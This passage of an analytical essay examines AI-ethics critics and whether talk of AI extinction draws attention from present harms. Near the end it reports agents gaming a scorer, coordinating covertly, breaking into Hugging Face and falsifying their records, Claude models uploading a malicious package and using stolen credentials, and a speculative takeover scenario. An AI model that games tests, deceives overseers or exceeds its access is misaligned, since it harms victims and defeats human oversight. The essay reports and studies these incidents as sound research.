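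Another panellist, David Krueger, said he feared autonomous agents, not chatbots. Bender replied that an agent is a text generator connected to other software, so "random actions" follow. Hanna said that people decide what to connect and how much control to give up, and that Krueger was drawing attention away from those people.

Two months later a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Random actions do not produce a coordinated break-in, and a model that can plan one can reason in any sense that affects the victim. Hanna's point holds up better. Torres attributes the incident to OpenAI, which had removed the agents' guardrails and tested them in a faulty enclosure.

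Gebru and Bender chose a different incident for an October 2026 Guardian article, excerpted in Slashdot's *Error-Prone AI Nearly Sparked World War Three Last Month* (2026). They relied on a CNN story that other major outlets had not verified. According to CNN, American forces had planned to board a Chinese ship because of an intelligence report that it was carrying parts for nuclear weapons. Moments before the operation, CNN said, officials found that someone had used a chatbot to generate the intelligence report and that it was wrong about the cargo.

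Gebru and Bender considered this story more serious than any about rogue machines, and lawmakers ignored it. But they are describing a way AI could start a world war between nuclear powers, which few people in AI safety would call a distraction. The two sides disagree here much more about how a catastrophe would begin than about whether AI could contribute to one.

### Buolamwini: who is already at risk

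Buolamwini keeps the word "existential" but applies it to a different group. In *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist*, an excerpt from her 2023 book *Unmasking AI*, she writes that "x-risk" makes her think of people whom AI is harming now or may harm next. She calls these people "excoded", and they include those denied hospital care, a transplant, a loan or a rented flat because of AI. She draws on the sociologist Johan Galtung's idea of structural violence, the harm that institutions do by keeping people from what they need, and concludes that AI "can kill us slowly".

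Her cases vary widely in severity. A patient who loses a transplant may die, while a rejected tenant may find another flat, so the word is more useful for drawing attention to people than for ranking dangers. She also argues that existing systems are more dangerous than hypothetical ones "because they are real". That is a good reason to act on existing systems now, but it does not show that hypothetical ones would do less harm.

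Of the four, Buolamwini is the most open to AI safety. She does not object to preventing fatal AI systems, and she points governments to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. But she rejects the leap from such weapons to sentient machines that destroy humankind. She also argues that if companies believe their tools could end humanity, they could decline to release them. The Future of Life Institute's signatories had asked the labs for something similar seven months earlier.

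Buolamwini's method is also close to Costanza-Chock's. Her doctoral thesis, *Facing the Coded Gaze with Evocative Audits and Algorithmic Audits* (2022), pairs the statistical audit with an "evocative audit", which lets an audience watch a system fail one person. Zuckerman (2021) describes the best-known example in *Hope and Joy*. Software detects a lighter-skinned woman's face but misses Buolamwini's until she puts on a white mask. He notes that it is hard to generalise from a sample of one. Costanza-Chock's story about the airport scanner is also an evocative audit, although it isn't called one. *Gender Shades* added statistical evidence to Buolamwini's mask demonstration, but the scanner story still has no equivalent statistics.

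### What they have worked on together

These people have worked together for years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be. Costanza-Chock was a senior research fellow at Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League when they took up a joint appointment at MIT, according to MIT Media Lab's *Sasha Costanza-Chock joins the Media Lab and Department of Urban Studies*. USENIX's *Sasha Costanza-Chock* lists them as the League's director of research and design, and Costanza-Chock and Buolamwini wrote the 2022 study of auditors together.

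Costanza-Chock did not supervise Buolamwini's doctorate. MIT's record of the thesis names Ethan Zuckerman as the only adviser, and MIT Media Lab's *Joy Buolamwini Dissertation Defense* lists Hal Abelson, Latanya Sweeney and Catherine D'Ignazio as the other committee members.

The link to Gebru is the 2024 G20 brief, which grew out of the survey *AI Commons*. Varon and colleagues spent the second half of 2023 searching Africa, the Americas and Europe for suitable organisations. They also asked ChatGPT for candidates, but most of its suggestions did not exist. Of the 234 entries, 47% were in North America. Fifteen were large technology companies, which the team included because of their influence over everyone else. Only ten were cooperatives and nine were social movements. The team found far more groups criticising AI than building it.

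In the brief, Varon, Costanza-Chock and Gebru asked governments to close that gap with public money. They wanted public contracts to favour data cooperatives and small local firms, and the public to hold shares, perhaps controlling ones, in any company built with public funds. They also asked governments to stop funding military AI. Their model in the T20 Brasil text is a federation of small African groups working on language technology. Gebru's own institute helps organise it, so she had a stake in the recommendation.

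### Where Costanza-Chock agrees and differs

| Question | Costanza-Chock | Gebru | Bender and Hanna | Buolamwini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is advanced AI a real prospect? | Unknown; in 2018 called a Singularity much the less likely danger | No | No | Treats it as hypothetical |
| Whom does the extinction story serve? | Large Western companies, according to co-written texts | AI companies and their billionaire backers | AI companies | Offers no theory of motive, but says it diverts resources and lawmakers' attention |
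| What counts as existential? | Losing asylum or a livelihood, according to a joint letter | Climate change, and the harms in the same joint letter | They reject the term as fearmongering | Being excoded |
| What should be done? | Audits, enforcement, economic alignment, community-run AI | Liability under existing law; small local models | Policy based on independent research into the harm of delegating authority to machines | Audits, public testimony, protections against lethal autonomous weapons |

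Gebru and Bender differ most from Costanza-Chock on whether harm comes from systems that fail or systems that work as intended. Gebru and Bender stress failures, such as the incident with the Chinese ship, which a more accurate chatbot would have prevented. The airport scanner Costanza-Chock describes did what its designers intended, and a more accurate one with the same two gender categories would pick out the same travellers. Costanza-Chock's argument therefore still applies as AI improves, while arguments based on unreliability weaken.

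It is also unknown whether Costanza-Chock accepts the TESCREAL account. The G20 brief cites a talk by Gebru and Torres on eugenics and AGI, but only where it discusses biased outputs, and it never mentions the seven TESCREAL ideologies. Costanza-Chock's own explanation, the matrix of domination, does not depend on these ideologies, since an immigration agency, for example, can sort people by its own priorities even if no one there has read longtermist work.

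Gebru told Duran that she asked Musk in 2015 whether climate change wasn't the existential risk. He answered that climate change would not kill every single human, whereas AI could. They were applying different thresholds for "existential", and no evidence about either danger could have settled that difference. Costanza-Chock seems closer to Gebru, having put ecological destruction at the centre of their September post, though the post does not use the word "existential".

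The overlap is greatest on remedies, especially holding companies legally accountable. Buolamwini went further in this direction in November 2025, when she joined the board of the Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights law organisation, according to People of Color in Tech's *Researcher Who Exposed Big Tech’s AI Bias Joins Civil Rights Law Organization* (2025). Its lawyers had been interested in her work for years. Zuckerman recalls that Sherrilyn Ifill, who then ran the organisation, brought her whole team to MIT because she expected "the next red-lining", the denial of loans to Black neighbourhoods, to happen by algorithm.

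These critics differ over how much AI to build. Costanza-Chock and Gebru want communities to develop their own AI, while Bender and Hanna worry about giving automated systems any authority. Costanza-Chock's airport scanner example lends some support to Bender and Hanna's concern, because a cooperative that ran the checkpoint with the same "male" and "female" buttons would still search the same people.

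## Does talk of extinction draw attention from present harms, and how do safety researchers reply?

No AI safety researcher appears to have answered Costanza-Chock by name. The replies address the distraction argument in general, usually as Gebru or the journal *Nature* made it. The most careful reply is *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, by Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025). In their reconstruction, talk of existential risk raises hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems nobody has built. For each effect they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it takes anything away from present harms. They find the argument "largely unsupported", though they allow that some trade-offs occur. They are not neutral, since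 Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter.

It is difficult to show that talk of extinction causes present harms to get less attention, because nobody can observe how much attention they would have got without it. The evidence therefore has to come from experiments or from comparisons over time.

| Area | What displacement would look like |
|---|---|
| Public concern | People who read about extinction worry less about bias or job losses than people who do not |
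| News coverage | Stories about present harms fall below their earlier trend when extinction stories rise |
| Money | Donors or companies turn down ethics work in order to pay for safety work |
| Lawmaking | Legislators drop or delay measures on present harms to make time for measures on catastrophe |

### Public concern

The best evidence is about what ordinary readers think. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people from Prolific, a paid survey site. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants read five headlines with their opening lines, all on one topic (existential threats, immediate harms or benefits), while a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite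 real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would differ only in the content they read. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated AI's capability to cause each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

Headlines about existential risk raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 in the first study and by a statistically insignificant 0.12 in the third. Participants in the third study thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

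One result from the second study suggests the opposite. People who had read existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the many hypotheses tested, the P value was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The larger third study found a rise of 0.11, with an uncorrected P value of 0.45. Those two numbers imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.18 to +0.40, which rules out a fall of 0.42 but not a small one.

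The experiments measured what people thought just after reading a few headlines, and the rating scales let them mark both dangers as high. The distraction argument is about scarce resources, such as a legislator's time or a foundation's budget, and Hoes and Gilardi did not study legislators or foundations. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present ones. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, goes further and treats the distraction claim as false.

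Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI and the falling sky* that catastrophe makes headlines, so people give it too much weight and overlook immediate threats. The paper does not measure this effect. It also cites a 2023 *Nature* poll of 1,600 scientists, in which 58% worried that AI tools could entrench bias and 55% that the tools would make fraud easier. The poll was taken in the same year as the extinction statements, so it suggests that these worries persisted despite the publicity, at least among scientists thinking about their own work.

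A broader analysis, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in late 2023, covers Google searches, Twitter followers, policies, grants and a comparison with environmentalism. Its author works in AI governance and leans towards the safety side. When searches for existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3 standard deviations and searches for copyright fell by 0.3. Searches for most other topics hardly changed. Critics such as Bender gained followers faster during the burst of extinction coverage. The author admits that each piece of evidence is weak, since some unmeasured event could have driven several of these trends at once. Swoboda and colleagues take much of their evidence on attention and funding from this analysis, so the two are not independent.

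### News coverage

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, collected 31,252 articles from news sites in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model to find the 12,385 articles that reported negative effects of AI and to sort those effects into seven categories. Among the American articles, which could each count in more than one category, 37.3% covered socioeconomic and environmental harm, 31.1% misuse, 20.2% discrimination and toxic content, and 20.0% the safety and failures of AI systems. The last category includes ordinary unreliability, so loss of control accounts for only part of that 20.0%.

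Reporters were still covering present harms, but these figures are averages over nearly three years and cannot show whether coverage changed. The period includes the spring of 2023, so a monthly count of the same articles could test whether stories about discrimination declined as extinction stories peaked. Allaham and colleagues instead compared coverage by country and political leaning.

Their comparison also shows that a single category can combine very different complaints. Right-leaning American outlets covered discrimination and toxicity in 36.1% of their articles on AI's harms, against 24.9% for left-leaning ones. Some of the right-leaning stories were complaints that Google's Gemini had drawn the founding fathers as people of colour, or that chatbots disfavoured conservatives. A rise in "discrimination" coverage might therefore not help the travellers Costanza-Chock writes about.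 Large studies of how people discuss AI are scarce, according to *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), and none of those it describes measures whether talk of extinction displaces attention to present harms.

### Money

AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates automated decision-making, argues that talk of extinction draws attention from present harms. In its position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) write that Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism, has directed $336 million to AI safety research. They take the figure from a 2023 overview on LessWrong and give no comparable total for AI ethics.

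Even with such a total, the comparison would not show that ethics groups lost money. Their loss would be the difference between what they received and what they would have received if nobody had talked about extinction. That difference depends on where the safety money would otherwise have gone, not on the size of the safety budget. Effective altruists also pay for malaria nets, so global health may have lost more than AI ethics did. Jecker and colleagues report that the philosopher William MacAskill, a leading longtermist, concedes that his view would move resources away from the global poor.

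The little evidence there is suggests that funding for work on present harms has grown. According to the forum analysis, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, an increase from $114,000 to about $443,000 a year. Ford's grants to Gebru's institute rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. However, foundations take months to decide, and interest in AI was growing everywhere, so this funding might have risen even faster without talk of extinction.

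The claim that attention to extinction displaces work on present harms is more plausible where both kinds of work share a budget, as they do inside an AI company. In August 2025, Loi and colleagues looked through job advertisements at OpenAI and Anthropic and found fewer research posts on societal impacts than on speculative dangers. They call this a qualitative inspection, and it covers only one point in time. Repeating the count over several years would be a fair test of the claim.

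### Lawmaking

Five months after the extinction statement, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that covered bias, fraud and job losses as well as the safety of the most powerful models. In 2024 California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues cite both as evidence that politicians were still paying attention to present harms. The examples are well chosen, but they do not show what lawmakers would have done if extinction risk had not also been on the agenda.

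Britain's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 is better evidence for the critics. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects close to existential risk, and one covered democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers replied that other international processes were better suited to present harms. Loi and colleagues also point out that a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, before he became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI. That shows access to Heinrich, but not that he neglected anything as a result. The House of Lords took the critics' side. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* describes its warning that exaggerated fears of apocalypse must not distract policymakers.

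President Trump later rescinded Biden's order, including its provisions on both bias and catastrophic risk. Since then, opposition to any AI regulation has probably hindered both critics of present harms and safety researchers more than either group has hindered the other.

### Can one policy serve both concerns?

Safety researchers and their defenders also argue that nobody has to choose between addressing present harms and preventing extinction. The philosopher Price writes in *Big bang, low bar* (2024) that good regulation has to deal with short-term and long-term risks together, because today's decisions limit tomorrow's. Loi and colleagues agree that the two kinds of work could inform each other in theory, but doubt it in practice because extinction always outranks present harms in longtermist calculations. However, people can fear AI without accepting those calculations. Jecker and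 colleagues complain that talk of extinction diverts attention from present harms, but they end by asking for attention to both.

Many remedies also overlap. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) found that both camps want strong regulation, impact assessments and outside scrutiny, and that both distrust the companies. Swoboda and colleagues concede that the overlap is incomplete. For example, removing bias from training data may do nothing to prevent loss of control. A regulator with one team of inspectors would still have to decide which risks to check for first.

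Price's main argument is that an improbable disaster can still deserve effort, and that the worse it would be, the less probable it must be before anyone can ignore it. This directly answers Costanza-Chock's 2018 essay, which ranked the two routes to erasure by likelihood alone. But the principle can be too strict. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing a space shuttle, which carried seven people on *Challenger*'s last flight. If the acceptable chance shrinks in proportion to the lives at stake, then for eight billion people it is (7 / 8,000,000,000) × (1 / 100,000), or roughly one in 100 trillion. Nobody could show that any technology is that safe, so under this principle anyone who could imagine a large enough disaster could veto any technology.

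Price replies that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are not tiny. In a survey that Hoes and Gilardi cite, the median machine learning researcher put the chance of an outcome such as extinction at 5%. Loi and colleagues answer that such surveys collect opinions about something that has never happened, while insurance tables are based on observed frequencies. They add that violations of rights could lead to equal danger, because they weaken democracies, and weak democracies fail to cooperate against existential threats. Price's principle would require attention to that chain of events as well. It is a reason to take an AI catastrophe seriously, but it doesn't determine how to divide a budget.

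### Are these risks still speculative?

Bristow and colleagues trace much of the quarrel to one disagreement about how likely AI is to escape human control. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) states the sceptical position most plainly. It claims that after 60 years none of the preconditions for such a catastrophe had appeared, including "strategic misalignment", but this claim was out of date within months.

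In July 2026 OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking exercises in which an agent must break into a program and retrieve a hidden string, the flag. Some exercises were impossible by mistake. The fullest account of what followed is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems.

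1. Agents with impossible exercises looked for ways to cheat, and noticed traces of other agents in a software store they all used.
2. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate turned the store into a message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.
3. They worked out how to calculate any flag, but wrongly believed that the scoring program would read their records and reject a flag obtained by cheating.
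4. They organised projects to fool the scorer. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, mostly to learn how the scorer worked.

The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. Some risked failing their own exercise to gain information for the group. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, an agent had falsified part of the record to show a different command from the one it ran.

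In September Anthropic published its assessment of the four break-ins by Claude models. The models had wrongly been told in their instructions that they had no internet access. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Anthropic's researchers later replayed the run with stronger hints that the targets were real, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

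Costanza-Chock's joke about companies passing off poor security as rogue agents has some support. Ross McKerchar of the security firm Sophos makes a similar argument in earnest in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, which treats the incidents as containment failures that ordinary security practice would have prevented. Anthropic agrees that proper isolation would have prevented its four incidents. Contrary to the joke, though, Anthropic first described them, in July, as closer to operational failures, and called the models' behaviour misaligned only after further study.

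The incidents show that developers can lose control of their own agents for days, and that agents can coordinate and deceive without being told to. They also had victims, so loss of control is a present harm as well as a predicted one. Anthropic did not discover the earliest of its break-ins, from January 2026, until August, a delay that bears on the sceptics' old question of whether people wouldn't just notice a dangerous AI and switch it off.

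The claim that AI could cause human extinction goes much further. OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test, and their activity died down as their runs ended. Anthropic found that its models had no goals beyond their assigned task, did not coordinate and did not try to evade oversight. An existential catastrophe would require AI systems to persist against resistance, acquire resources and gain enough power to disable governments, and none of these incidents came close to that.

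Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, is far more alarmed. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she considers the attack "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating known six months earlier. She imagines agents hiding a copy of themselves inside an AI company, recruiting newer models, and gradually controlling the company while governments come to depend on its products. The 50% figure is her personal judgement, and there is no scale for measuring progress toward a takeover. But she also expects that frontier agents will probably be capable of the first step by about the end of February 2027, so part of her view can be tested soon.

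### Audits and lawsuits after the break-ins

After the attack, METR called for independent investigators with deep access to companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini had called for compulsory independent audits in 2022, so the two camps have proposed similar remedies. METR's own investigation also had an old problem of auditing, in that OpenAI invited the investigators, set the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information. METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, but it acknowledges that its wish not to deter other companies from inviting outsiders influenced its drafting. A legal right of access would remove that pressure because investigators would not need an invitation.

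On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Whether the suit supports Costanza-Chock's argument for enforcing existing law depends on which laws the case rests on. In September the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, mentioned consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights law, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). None of these laws requires a special rule about AI. Florida had already sued OpenAI in June under product liability and negligence law over harm to ChatGPT's users, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026).

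But California also has newer legal tools. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026) reports a claim that OpenAI broke the state's new AI safety law, which OpenAI denies. Bonta also obtained binding security commitments from OpenAI when he cleared its restructuring in 2025. Those commitments were in force when the agents attacked Hugging Face. Either they did not cover test environments, in which case the state needs broader rules, or nobody checked that OpenAI was keeping them, which would support Costanza-Chock's complaint about unused powers.

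The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* adds that a coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI. In this case, alarm about runaway agents led officials to hold a large AI company to account, as AI ethics scholars had long urged. Still, lawyers who work on the Hugging Face matter have less time for biased hiring software. The caseloads of these offices over the next few years would be a better test of whether such alarm displaces work on present harms than anything yet published.
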